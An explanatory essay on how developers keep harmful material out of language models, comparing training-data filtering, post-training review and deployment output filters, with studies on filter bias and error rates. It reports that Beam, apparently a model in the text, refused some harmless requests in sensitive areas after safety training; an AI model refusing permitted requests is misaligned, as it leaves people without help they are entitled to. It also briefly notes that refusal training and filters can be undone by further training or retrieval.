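# Filtering Training Data or Reviewing Model Outputs: Two Ways of Dealing with Harmful Material in AI Models

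## At what points can harmful material be kept out of a model or its answers?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to continue a piece of writing. Much of that text comes from the public web, which includes insults, threats, dangerous instructions and records of crimes. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), researchers have found toxic, abusive and illegal content in datasets that developers commonly use. A model that learns from such material may reproduce it or help someone act on it.

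Developers have two broad ways to deal with harmful material. They can remove it before the model learns from it, or they can let the model learn from broad data, pay people to review its outputs, and train it to behave better. Filtering happens once, over billions of documents that hardly anyone reads. Review covers a tiny fraction of that amount, but people have to read it closely, and the worst material tends to need the closest reading. Some reviewers develop secondary trauma, which is trauma symptoms caused by exposure to other people's suffering rather than by an event they lived through.

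Few developers rely on only one method. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers combining safeguards in training, at deployment and in later monitoring, a strategy known as defence-in-depth. The methods also require some of the same work. A filter is often a program trained on labelled examples, and people may have had to read and label them, as workers in Nairobi did for OpenAI.

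### Three kinds of harmful material

Different kinds of harmful material need different handling. Illegal material, above all images of child sexual abuse, has to be kept out of the training data regardless of its effect on the model. Possessing such images is a crime in most countries, and every new copy wrongs the victim again. The law also restricts how testers can use a finished model. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes child-safety tests that used only text and stayed within legal limits.

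Toxic language is a problem of propensity, meaning a model's tendency to behave in some way, because a model needs no rare fact to be insulting. The concern with dual-use knowledge is instead what the model knows. Such knowledge, which includes some laboratory methods in virology, has legitimate uses but could also help someone cause serious harm.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suspect that filters work better on knowledge than on propensities such as rudeness. Precise scientific facts come from a small subset of documents, so removing those documents can leave a real gap in the model's knowledge, while rudeness has no such narrow source. They offer this hypothesis to reconcile their own success in filtering biology with other groups' mixed results on toxic text.

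One of the more surprising results on propensity comes from *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). They trained small models on 600 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and varied how much of the training used only safe text. Under ordinary sampling, the models trained only on safe text were the least safe before any later correction. The comparison models had been trained on harmful material in treated form, for instance rewritten with an explanation of the danger or turned into a request and a refusal. The result is therefore evidence against relying on deletion alone, but much weaker evidence that untreated toxic text benefits a model.

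### Collection

Suppose an old thread on a public web forum is mostly ordinary talk, but a few posts abuse an ethnic group and one gives technical details about a dangerous pathogen.

The first person who can stop harmful material is a content moderator, who decides whether users' posts may stay on a platform. Content moderators are one kind of reviewer. A reviewer is anyone a company pays to read or view material and judge it. Outsourcing firms employ many reviewers on behalf of technology companies.

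If the moderator misses the thread, a crawler (a program that copies web pages) may save a copy, which will remain even if the thread is later deleted from the forum. The November 2026 archive from Common Crawl, which publishes such copies for anyone to use, holds 2.2 billion pages. Developers use archives like this one, their own crawlers and other sources to assemble a corpus, the text or images on which they train a model. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts that model's corpus at more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images.

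### Filtering the corpus

Developers can keep harmful material away from a model altogether only before training starts. A training-data filter removes documents, or parts of them, from the corpus. The crudest filters use a list of words. More discriminating ones use a classifier, a small model that scores how likely a text or image is to belong to a category such as "harmful". The filter removes anything that scores above a threshold set by the developer.

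O'Brien and colleagues used both a blocklist and a classifier to filter out dual-use biology. Their program first searched each document for terms on the blocklist. Documents with fewer than two of those terms, about 92% of the main corpus, passed without further checks. In the two-step version of the filter, a classifier trained partly on expert-labelled examples then scored the rest. The forum thread would probably be flagged at the first step because of the pathogen post, and the classifier's score would then determine whether it was removed. Without that post, the thread would pass despite its slurs, because the blocklist was made up of biology terms.

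The filter also makes mistakes. A false positive is harmless material that the filter removes, and a false negative is harmful material that it keeps. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but adds false positives, and raising it does the opposite. No threshold eliminates both. At web scale, errors also have several other causes, including the number of languages and the way harm depends on context.

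To find known illegal images, companies use hash-matching, in which a program computes a short fingerprint of each file and compares it with those of images that investigators have already identified. In The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg story, Amazon said that its scans of training data flagged hundreds of thousands of files in 2025, which it removed before training and reported to the US clearinghouse for such material. Amazon used what it called an "over-inclusive threshold" and acknowledged a high percentage of false positives. Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, explains that loose matching can produce false matches, and infers that at such volumes probably nobody checked the matches by eye.

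That caution does little harm to training, because losing a few hundred thousand harmless pictures hardly affects a model. The burden fell on the clearinghouse instead. Amazon had no record of where the files came from, so investigators could not trace them, and no later stage can repair that loss.

A filter can remove part of a document instead of all of it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that cutting individual tokens suppressed unwanted abilities as effectively as cutting whole documents, with less damage to the abilities the researchers wanted to keep. In the forum thread, this would mean removing the pathogen post and keeping the discussion around it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used methods other than deletion. They rewrote unsafe pages into safer ones, generated examples of refusals, and tagged unsafe text with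 a special marker so that a program could later steer the model away from it.

People read very little of this data. For Beam, Reflection AI started with 245 billion raw web pages and had 97 billion left after removing exact duplicates. Reading one of those every second, without sleeping, would take about 3,000 years. The company instead had an AI judge score a random sample of a few thousand documents from each subject area, and used the scores to choose rules for the rest. By the end, its English web text had shrunk from about 101 trillion tokens to 6.7 trillion.

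Nearly all of that reduction came from removing duplicate and low-quality text, but a well-written page can still be dangerous. For safety, Reflection AI filtered out sexual content and removed or redacted personal data. It lists detectors for individual kinds of harm as future work, so the forum thread could have passed the filters if it was written well enough.

### Pre-training

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text from the corpus. For each piece of text, the model predicts what comes next, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the right answer a little more likely. Beam's training went through its selected English web text about one and a half times on average, so the thread might have come up once or twice.

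Training on the thread shifts a great many weights by tiny amounts, and trillions of other tokens shift the same weights, so a developer can't isolate the thread's effect afterwards and delete it. The certain remedy is to remove the thread from the corpus and pre-train again from the beginning, which repeats what is often the most expensive stage. Researchers have also proposed "unlearning" methods, which try to suppress particular knowledge in a finished model, but O'Brien and colleagues report that existing versions remain vulnerable to attack and prone to side effects.

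### Post-training

After pre-training, a model can continue text but does not consistently answer questions or decline to. Developers teach it how to behave during post-training, which is also when people begin to review text closely.

An annotator is a reviewer who labels or ranks texts, images or model outputs so that a model can learn from the labels. Suppose a user asks for a string of insults about the ethnic group in the forum thread, and the model produces two candidate answers, one abusive and one that declines. The annotator marks the second as better. With many such judgements, developers can train the model towards the answers people prefer, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The annotator sees only the model's answers, not the thread or the many similar pages in its training data. A red-teamer tries to make the model produce harmful output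 in order to find its weaknesses, and developers use the findings in the next round of training. Anthropic says in its system card for the models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 that it engages crowd workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", in addition to filtering its data.

Software now does some of this work. To train Beam, Reflection AI combined human-curated examples from vendors with synthetic ones, and used an AI judge to score the model's answers during reinforcement learning. The judge penalised both harmful answers and needless refusals. During that stage, the model's refusal of harmful requests improved by 8.3% in relative terms, but its willingness to answer harmless ones fell by 10.5%. A later stage partly reversed both changes. The finished model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests on the company's own test and answered 81.5%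 of the harmless ones. Those harmless requests came from sensitive subject areas, where refusals are most likely; on a sample of everyday prompts, Beam refused 2.3%.

Post-training can therefore do much to counter the effect of the abusive posts, which affect how the model behaves. It is less effective against knowledge of the pathogen, because a model that declines to discuss a subject may still contain the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues point to evidence that further training can quickly restore suppressed abilities. Maini and colleagues also describe unsafe patterns from pre-training as hard to remove once learned.

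### Deployment

Once the public is using the model, the developer can still add an output filter, a program that checks the model's answers and blocks harmful ones before users see them. Similar programs can check users' requests. These programs are also classifiers with thresholds and make the same two kinds of error, but a developer can adjust them within days without changing the model. OpenAI says it protects against the misuse of its models for cyberattacks with layers of trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and detection after the event.

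According to Anthropic's system card, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 have identical weights but differ in this last layer. Vetted partners get Mythos 5, while the public gets Fable 5, which has additional classifiers for topics including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. If a classifier triggers in Anthropic's apps, an older model answers instead and the user receives a notice. Fable 5 still has whatever dangerous knowledge Mythos 5 has, because the classifiers can keep that knowledge from reaching users but don't remove it from the model. Anthropic also says it prioritized broad coverage over precision in order to launch sooner, which in practice means accepting more false positives.

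A developer can enforce an output filter only while it runs the model itself. Beam is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights, run it without a filter and train it further, and nobody can recall the copies. The developer's only lasting influence on such a model is through what went into the weights, which is the main reason O'Brien and colleagues turned to filtering the training data.

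But even if the corpus filter is perfect, a chatbot can still encounter the same page after training. *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's plain-language account of that study, describes a test in which filtered models answered biology questions. They scored close to chance from memory, but came near the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant scientific abstract. If the forum thread is still online and the chatbot can search the web, it can retrieve the pathogen post when a user asks about it, and then only the trained refusals and the output filter can stop the answer.

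## Why was it hard to filter harmful material out of web-scale training data?

Web-scale training data is too large to filter in the most obvious way, by having people read it. Suppose a developer has one billion documents and a person needs 30 seconds to read and judge each. The job would take about 8.3 million hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, that would occupy about 4,200 people for a year, even if nobody checked anyone else's decisions. A single monthly archive from Common Crawl can hold more than two billion pages.

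Developers therefore used programs to read the documents. The programs had to be fast as well as accurate, because even a tenth of a second per document adds up to more than three years on a single processor for a billion documents. Much of the difficulty was engineering. Programs cost money to run and make mistakes, and a bigger budget or a better program reduces the mistakes. But some of the difficulty was in defining harm. A slur can be an attack in one post and part of the victim's account of that attack in the next. If careful people disagree about whether a page is harmful, more computing won't settle the question. Both problems produce false positives, so they are easy to confuse.

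### How the older filters worked

The check that takes the least computation uses only a page's address. A program drops any page whose domain or full address is on a list of banned sites, without processing the text. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), which describes a version of the web corpus OSCAR, used a list called UT1 in this way to identify adult content. Schools commonly use UT1 to control what pupils can open. Its maintainer updates it two or three times a week, and the adult section has about 3.7 million entries. Such a list works for sites devoted to pornography, but it is little use against the forum thread imagined earlier, where a few bad posts sit among ordinary talk on a site that nobody would ban. It also can't include sites created since its last update.

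A word blocklist filters pages by their text. The best-documented case is C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google researchers made from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. Besides removing fragments, placeholder text and non-English pages, they dropped any page that contained even one word from a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) point out in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* that the list was first made to keep rude words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions. Withholding a suggestion does little harm to a search engine, but applying the list to a corpus also removes everything else on each matching page.

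Dodge and colleagues published C4 with and without the blocklist step. The blocklist reduced C4 from 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens to 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens, removing less than 8% of the documents but about 21% of the text. The removed pages averaged roughly 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the pages that stayed, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

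A toxicity classifier is less crude, because it scores a passage as a whole. For the Perspective API, a widely used classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, annotators marked online forum comments that contained insults, threats, profanity or attacks on people's identity. The classifier learned from these labels to give any text a score between 0 and 1. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) explains that the score is meant to be a probability, so a text that scores 0.7 is more likely to be toxic than one that scores 0.5, but not necessarily nastier.

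*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) reports that Jigsaw's documentation recommends thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, which leaves developers much to decide. Welbl and colleagues used lower thresholds, keeping 85% of C4's documents at 0.2, 57% at 0.1 and only 22% at 0.05. A threshold of 0.3 should remove less than one of 0.2, yet Longpre and colleagues kept just 61% of C4 at 0.3, probably in part because they started from a version without the blocklist step. Longpre's team also warns that a company can change the classifier behind its interface, so results may not be repeatable. A published threshold is therefore of little use without the exact classifier and corpus.

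### When nearly everything is harmless

Take the billion documents again, and suppose that 0.1% of them, or one million, are harmful. A classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That sounds like a good classifier, and it gives the right verdict on about 99% of all documents. The results look like this:

| | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful documents (1 million) | 950,000 | 50,000 |
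| Harmless documents (999 million) | about 10 million | about 989 million |

More than nine in ten of the removals are mistakes, and 50,000 harmful documents still get through. The mistaken removals are mostly due to the rarity of harmful documents. Harmless documents outnumber harmful ones by about a thousand to one, so even a small error rate on them produces more removals than a high success rate on harmful documents. To remove no more harmless documents than harmful ones, the classifier would need a false-positive rate below 0.1%, less than a tenth of its present rate. If 4% of documents were harmful, the same classifier would remove 38 million harmful documents and fewer than 10 million harmless ones, though it would miss 2 million harmful ones.

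Losing 10 million harmless documents matters little if they are a random 1% of the corpus. But if the false positives cluster in a few subjects, or in the writing of a few groups of people, a model can lose much of what it would have learned from them. The developer could have people check every document the classifier flagged, which would take about 46 working years at 30 seconds each. A large company could afford that, but the reviewers would have to read the material that the filter picked out as harmful.

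Images of child sexual abuse are extremely rare in web-scale data. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studies the abuse of online services, reported finding such images in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. The nonprofit LAION had indexed some 5.8 billion images, according to Fortune (2023). Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports hundreds of known abuse images, while Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports more than 1,000.

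Even the higher count is about one image in several million. To find them, a classifier with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 58 million images. Thiel's team instead used hash-matching, which makes far fewer false matches but can find only images that investigators have already catalogued. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the team checked only a subset of the files, so the dataset probably contained thousands more.

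Almost everyone agrees that such images don't belong in a training set, so the failure here was in checking the data, not in defining what to exclude. In an interview with Fortune, Thiel blamed a competitive field in which many projects were "effectively rushed to market". LAION took the dataset down and in August 2024 released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, which removed the links it had identified as leading to suspected abuse material. This did not change the models that developers had already trained on the old version.

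Another engineering problem is that a word list or toxicity classifier works only in the languages its makers covered. Welbl and colleagues note that in 2021 the Perspective API had toxicity classifiers for English and six other languages. OSCAR had text labelled as 166 languages at the time. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) looked at the data, which few developers had done, and found that the language labels were often wrong. They recruited 51 volunteers, who together knew about 70 languages, to examine up to 100 lines from each of 205 language collections in five public datasets.

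Fifteen of the collections had no usable text in the sample, and in 87, fewer than half the sampled lines were usable. Much of the text labeled as Shona in one dataset was Kinyarwanda, a language from a different part of Africa, so a filter for abusive Shona would be useless on it. The volunteers saw little offensive text overall, but for 11 languages in CCAligned, a dataset of paired translations, more than 10% of the sample was pornographic. These figures are rough because the samples were tiny and some volunteers relied on dictionaries to check languages they didn't speak.

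Few people had noticed the problem because the biggest languages were in good shape and dominated any average. Filtering the smaller languages automatically meant losing much of their good text. When Kreutzer and colleagues ran a stronger language classifier over the worst CCAligned collections, the median share of text in the right languages rose from 13.8% to 43.9%, but the filter threw away 77.5% of the good text. For Lingala, a language of central Africa, that left about 3,000 sentences out of 22,000, which is probably too few to build anything with. Developers can tolerate such losses in English because it has so much more text.

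### Whose words count as harmful

The blocklist for C4, a dataset of web text, removed any page that contained a listed word. If a slur against an ethnic group was on the list, the filter would have removed an entire forum thread that contained it, as well as a page on which a member of that group describes hearing it, or one on which friends from the group use it among themselves.

To see what the list had removed, Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 excluded documents and used a program to sort them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine and health, or about law and politics. Among the identity words the researchers tracked, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to get a document excluded. The researchers also read a small random sample of the excluded pages that mentioned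 "lesbian" or "gay". Most were offensive or sexual, but 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were not, including pages about same-sex marriage and dating.

Dodge and colleagues estimated which variety of English each document was in, using a statistical model that other researchers had built from 60 million tweets with known locations and from US census data. The blocklist had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in what the model calls Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% for White-aligned English. A model built from tweets may misclassify web pages, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but such errors are unlikely to explain the nearly sevenfold difference between African American and White-aligned English.

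However, African American English was scarce in C4 mainly because of the crawl and the other filters, not the blocklist. Documents in that dialect made up 0.07% of the finished corpus, and would have made up only about 0.1% without the blocklist, judging by the removal rates.

Dodge and colleagues advise against using blocklists on web data, mainly because harmful text is hard to define. Whether a word offends depends on who says it to whom. Hateful text often contains no listed word, because people can express contempt through hints and polite phrasing. A longer list would catch more slurs but also remove more harmless pages that contain them.

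A classifier should do better because it learns from whole comments, but it can also learn misleading patterns from how those comments are labeled. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) describes two such patterns, drawing on earlier research. Crowd workers who don't know African American English tend to mislabel it as toxic. Words like "gay" and "Muslim" also appear more often in toxic comments than elsewhere, because much real abuse names the minorities it targets. A classifier trained on these comments can then give high toxicity scores to harmless text that is written in the dialect or mentions one of these groups.

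Xu and colleagues tested the consequences of this on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that had already been trained. They applied four methods of reducing toxic output, all based on the same set of labelled comments, and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. One method made perplexity 2.1 times higher on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3 times higher on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Before treatment, GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times higher on African American English than on White-aligned English. That ratio rose to almost 400 as the team increased the strength of another method. Crowd workers also rated the treated models' continuations of African American English prompts as worse in topic, fluency and style.

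None of those four methods filters a pre-training corpus, so the evidence about filtering is indirect. One comes close, because it trains a model further on only the text that annotators had labelled non-toxic. And a corpus filter that uses a classifier trained on similar labels would probably have similar blind spots.

Better labels would help, but only if annotators agree on what they are labelling. Welbl and colleagues asked 49 annotators to judge model outputs for toxicity, with at least three judgements for each output. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance, they scored 0.48, about the same as annotators in earlier research. People typically disagree about cases such as sarcasm and angry political remarks.

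*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) reported a higher number, 0.77, for two in-house experts at Microsoft, each with more than five years' experience. They labelled web pages independently, then discussed their disagreements to refine the guidelines. The tasks differed, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, it seems that a company can define harm fairly well for its own purposes by writing detailed rules and training people in them. Those rules embody the company's view of harm, which people elsewhere may not share. Mendu and colleagues give the example of a page recommending head massages, which could offend readers in cultures that hold the head sacred.

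### What filtering did to the models

Studies from this period agree that filters reduced toxic output. Welbl and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion weights on C4, one on the full corpus and others on versions filtered at the three thresholds above. They gave each model the openings of passages from the web and had it write 25 continuations of each. For 44% of the harmless openings, the model trained on the full corpus wrote at least one continuation that the Perspective API rated as toxic. The strictest filter cut that to 17%. For openings that were already toxic, the figure fell from 87% to 41%.

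The strictest filter also made the model worse at predicting text. The filtered model predicted ordinary web text about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size, and its accuracy on a standard test of predicting the last word of a passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. The filter removed 78% of the training documents, which may explain some of the decline, though the researchers saw no sign that the model had memorised the smaller corpus. Fluency suffered less, and annotators who read the outputs noticed hardly any difference in grammar or clarity.

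Filtering worsened the model's predictions more for some groups than for others. On Wikipedia sentences about actors, the unfiltered model predicted text about women and men equally well, and filtering made it worse at both, but more so for women. Among the ethnic groups in the test, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. They also worsened more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in White-aligned English. The bias that Xu and colleagues had found in treated models therefore also appeared in models trained on filtered corpora.

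Part of the remaining toxicity came from errors in the scoring. After the strongest interventions, annotators judged most of the outputs with high toxicity scores harmless. Among outputs scoring above 0.5 from the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, 30.2% contained the word "gay". A developer who kept lowering the filter's threshold to improve the score would mainly have been teaching the model to avoid mentioning gay people.

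Welbl and colleagues also tested filtering the outputs of a model trained on the unfiltered corpus. A separate classifier checked up to four outputs and returned the first acceptable one, or the least toxic if none passed. With harmless openings, this reduced the figure from 44% to 5%, well below what the strictest corpus filter achieved. Using both filters reduced it to 1%. For toxic language, at least on this benchmark, filtering outputs was more effective and far cheaper than training a new model.

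Longpre and colleagues looked for another kind of side effect by training 28 models, each with 1.5 billion weights, on data that varied in age, source and filtering. The models trained on the most heavily filtered text were the least likely to produce toxic language, but they were also the worst at recognising it, even after the researchers had trained every model to do so. This matters to platforms, which want models to help content moderators find abuse. Models trained with the reverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents, recognised toxic language best. Later experiments tested whether toxic text is useful in training more generally.

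With a threshold of 0.3, average performance on about 30 sets of questions unrelated to toxicity also fell by 2.7%. Longpre and colleagues caution that a smaller corpus might be the cause. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because average performance rose slightly when a filter for writing quality removed more than half the corpus. However, each version was too expensive to train more than once, so differences of one or two per cent could be due to chance.

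The quality filter increased toxic output. Documents with high toxicity scores were on average of higher quality than the rest. Books were among the best-written sources and had the most profane and sexual content. Given these results, Longpre and colleagues suggest that during pre-training developers should prioritise a model's ability to recognise toxic language, since other methods can curb its toxic output later.

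Image filters had similar side effects. OpenAI filtered explicit and violent pictures out of the training data for DALL-E 2, the image generator it released in 2022. It chose to accept many false positives because it considered adding data later easier than making a model forget. The filter removed about 5% of the dataset, including many harmless pictures, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then compared versions of GLIDE, DALL-E 2's predecessor, trained on filtered and unfiltered images. The version trained on filtered images produced less explicit and graphic material.

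Filtering the training data also led DALL·E 2 to produce more images of men and fewer of women. Bouchard summarises OpenAI's explanation and remedy in *How OpenAI Reduces risks for DALL·E 2*. Women appear more often than men in sexual images, so the classifier may have learned to associate women with sexual content and wrongly removed more of their ordinary pictures. To compensate, OpenAI gave extra weight in training to the kinds of image that the filter had removed more often. If a filter removes half the dog pictures from a set of cat and dog pictures, for instance, each remaining dog picture can count twice. This restores the proportions but not the variety, because the model never sees the removed pictures.

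The *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes how OpenAI loosened its filters on sexual and violent images for that model. This enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women. OpenAI could do this partly because it had other safeguards in place by then, including refusals by ChatGPT. The earlier filters had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, for two possible reasons that call for different remedies. The classifier may have wrongly flagged harmless pictures of women, which would be an engineering fault. Publicly available pictures may also sexualise women more often than men, in which case even a perfect filter would remove more pictures of women.

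### What remained by 2025

Maini and colleagues observed in 2025 that pre-training datasets still contained toxic content, although most developers applied at least simple filters for web addresses and bad words. Mendu and colleagues tried to measure how much. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o classify three million English web pages, a million each from raw Common Crawl, C4 and the more recent filtered corpus FineWeb. They instructed it to separate "toxic" pages, which promote or carry out something harmful, from "topical" ones, which discuss it for a legitimate purpose. For example, a page with advice on recovering from an eating disorder is topical, while one that encourages the disorder is toxic.

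| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, all kinds | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Toxic: sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Toxic: self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Topical, all kinds | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The filters on C4 and FineWeb worked mainly against sexual content. Hateful and violent pages made up a slightly larger share of the filtered corpora than of the raw crawl, because quality filters discard many shopping pages. This raises the share of nearly everything else, including news and discussion. FineWeb ended with almost the same share of toxic pages as the unfiltered web, and three times the share of topical pages that a crude filter would misclassify as toxic.

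These percentages depend on the judgement of GPT-4o, which Mendu and colleagues checked against 491 pages labelled by their experts. The experts agreed with 87% of its toxic labels, and it found 79% of the pages they considered toxic, compared with 51% for the Perspective API. The sample contained many difficult and harmful pages, so these results can't be applied directly to a whole crawl, where most pages are harmless, as in the arithmetic above. Performance also dropped sharply when the researchers gave the same instructions to other companies' models.

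Running a large model over billions of pages is expensive, so the team used GPT-4o's labels to train a much smaller classifier, HarmFormer, with 149 million weights. Its results varied with the kind of harm. It found 88% of the sexual pages, and 92% of the pages it flagged as sexual were correctly flagged. For hate and violence, it found 44% of the pages, and 59% of its flags were correct. Most of its false positives were pages that report a hateful statement or a violent act without endorsing it. A classifier can recognize a pornographic page by its vocabulary, but a news report and a piece of propaganda may quote the same words for different purposes. Newer filters for dual-use knowledge are appealing partly because they only have to identify a subject, not the writer's attitude towards it.

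HarmFormer is also limited to processing 1,024 tokens at a time. A filter that checks only the opening of a long forum thread would miss an abusive post near the end. Splitting each page into pieces and checking them all avoids that, but it takes more compute and gives the classifier more chances to raise a false alarm.

The unequal treatment that Dodge and colleagues had found persisted in some newer filters. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on five samples of about 100,000 English pages each from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot. They matched the people named in those pages to a database of 10.8 million people and counted whose mentions each filter removed. C4's old blocklist removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Among people from formerly colonised countries or minorities, it removed 3% of women's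 mentions and 1.6% of men's. Two of the three toxicity classifiers removed women's mentions at more than twice the rate of men's, though they removed less than 1% of mentions in every group. With the Perspective API, the difference was negligible.

Some of this follows from the filters' purpose. The most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions were removed was pornographic actor, which is not among the most common occupations of the Western women in the samples. A developer who wants no pornography in the corpus would accept those removals. The study covers only people prominent enough to have a database entry, so it can't show how filters affect text about everyone else. It also doesn't examine how a model trained on the filtered text behaves.

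The filters also disagreed widely, which is more troubling for anyone choosing one. On the same text, the Perspective API flagged 459 sentences, a classifier called profanity-check flagged 2,155, and a third classifier, trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, flagged 2,649. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the third classifier flagged. Of the two word lists, C4's mostly matched words about sex, while one written to catch hate speech mostly matched words about race, though "married to" was also among its five most frequent matches. These disagreements came from the filter makers' different ideas of harm, not from random errors in applying a shared one.

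Quality filters could not replace filters for harmful material. One that kept pages resembling Wikipedia removed 15% of all sentences but left over 90% of those the harm filters had flagged. A stricter quality filter removed 45% of all sentences but still left 69% of the flagged ones.

Stranisci and Hardmeier also surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets to see how developers filtered harmful material in practice. They found eight approaches, from choosing only trusted sources to using toxicity classifiers, but fewer and fewer developers published enough detail for anyone to repeat the filtering. The reports for ten models, including GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and an early Claude, mentioned no filter for harmful material. Google's report on its Gemma models covered the subject in a couple of sentences. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that, after a burst of interest around 2021,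 developers largely turned from filtering the corpus to correcting the model after pre-training.

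## Why did developers train on broad data and correct the model afterwards?

Developers changed how much work they did on models after pre-training more than they changed how they filtered training data for harm. The usual account is that they began by filtering harmful material out of their training data, found that this worked badly, and turned to correcting models after pre-training. Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey of technical reports supports part of this account, but some of the best-known models don't fit it. OpenAI chose the text for GPT-2 and GPT-3 mainly by its quality, so it had no policy of filtering for harm to give up, and in 2024 it described more such filtering than it had in 2023.

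### What developers disclosed

Longpre and colleagues distinguish filters that define what to remove from filters that define what to keep. C4's list of bad words is the first kind, and OpenAI's early filters were the second. For GPT-2, according to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), OpenAI took web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to in posts with at least three "karma", the points that other users award by voting. The votes were a rough sign that somebody had found the page worth reading. A page full of slurs could still qualify if enough people liked the post that linked to it.

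GPT-3 needed far more text, and OpenAI took most of it from Common Crawl. In its 2020 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI explains that lightly filtered versions of the crawl tended to be of lower quality than curated datasets. It therefore kept only pages that resembled sources it already trusted, which cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, a little over 1%. Training went through Wikipedia more than three times on average but covered less than half of the filtered crawl. The paper's account of the dataset covers quality, duplicates and overlap with test questions, but not harm. OpenAI also did no fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples) for the experiments in the paper, so GPT-3 as first described had neither a dedicated filter for harmful text nor a later correction for it.

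Google's researchers filtered more for harm, though mostly for sexual material. They applied a blocklist to C4. For Gopher, a model described in December 2021, Google's AI lab DeepMind removed explicit pages from the web text with SafeSearch, the filter built for Google's search engine. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) notes that SafeSearch mainly catches pornography.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a system card, a document on the model's risks and safeguards. According to the card, OpenAI used classifiers and a word list to find documents likely to contain "inappropriate erotic text content" and removed them before pre-training. It then used RLHF as its "primary method" for shaping the model's behaviour. Stranisci and Hardmeier overlook this passage when they count GPT-4 among the models whose reports mention no filter for harmful material.

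OpenAI withheld nearly everything else about the data, citing competition and safety. *Dolma* (2024), a paper on an openly documented corpus, found nothing in the GPT-4 report on the size of GPT-4's training data, its quality filters or its handling of personal data. OpenAI may have filtered out hateful or violent text as well, but the card doesn't mention this and outsiders can't check.

Meta made the clearest decision against filtering. *Llama 2* (2023), its paper on the open-weight model of that name, says the company left out certain sites known to hold a lot of personal information about private individuals but did no additional filtering. Meta gave three reasons: the model would be useful for more tasks, such as detecting hate speech; the company would avoid accidentally erasing demographic groups from the data; and the model would need fewer examples during safety training. Meta also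 warned developers not to deploy Llama 2 without significant safety tuning.

Llama 2's training corpus wasn't especially toxic. Meta ran a hate-speech classifier over a tenth of the English text, and about 0.2% of documents scored 0.5 or higher. But the pre-trained models did no better than other models on toxicity, and Meta speculated that its light filtering might be why, though the evidence for this is thin. On ToxiGen, a benchmark of text about minority groups, the four Llama 2 models produced toxic text 21% to 26% of the time, and models from two other developers did so 15% to 23% of the time.

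Meta seems to have moved back slightly toward filtering with its next model, Llama 3. *Toxicity of the Commons* reports that Meta kept pages from blocklisted web addresses out of the training corpus. This would remove much of the pornography but little of the abuse on ordinary sites.

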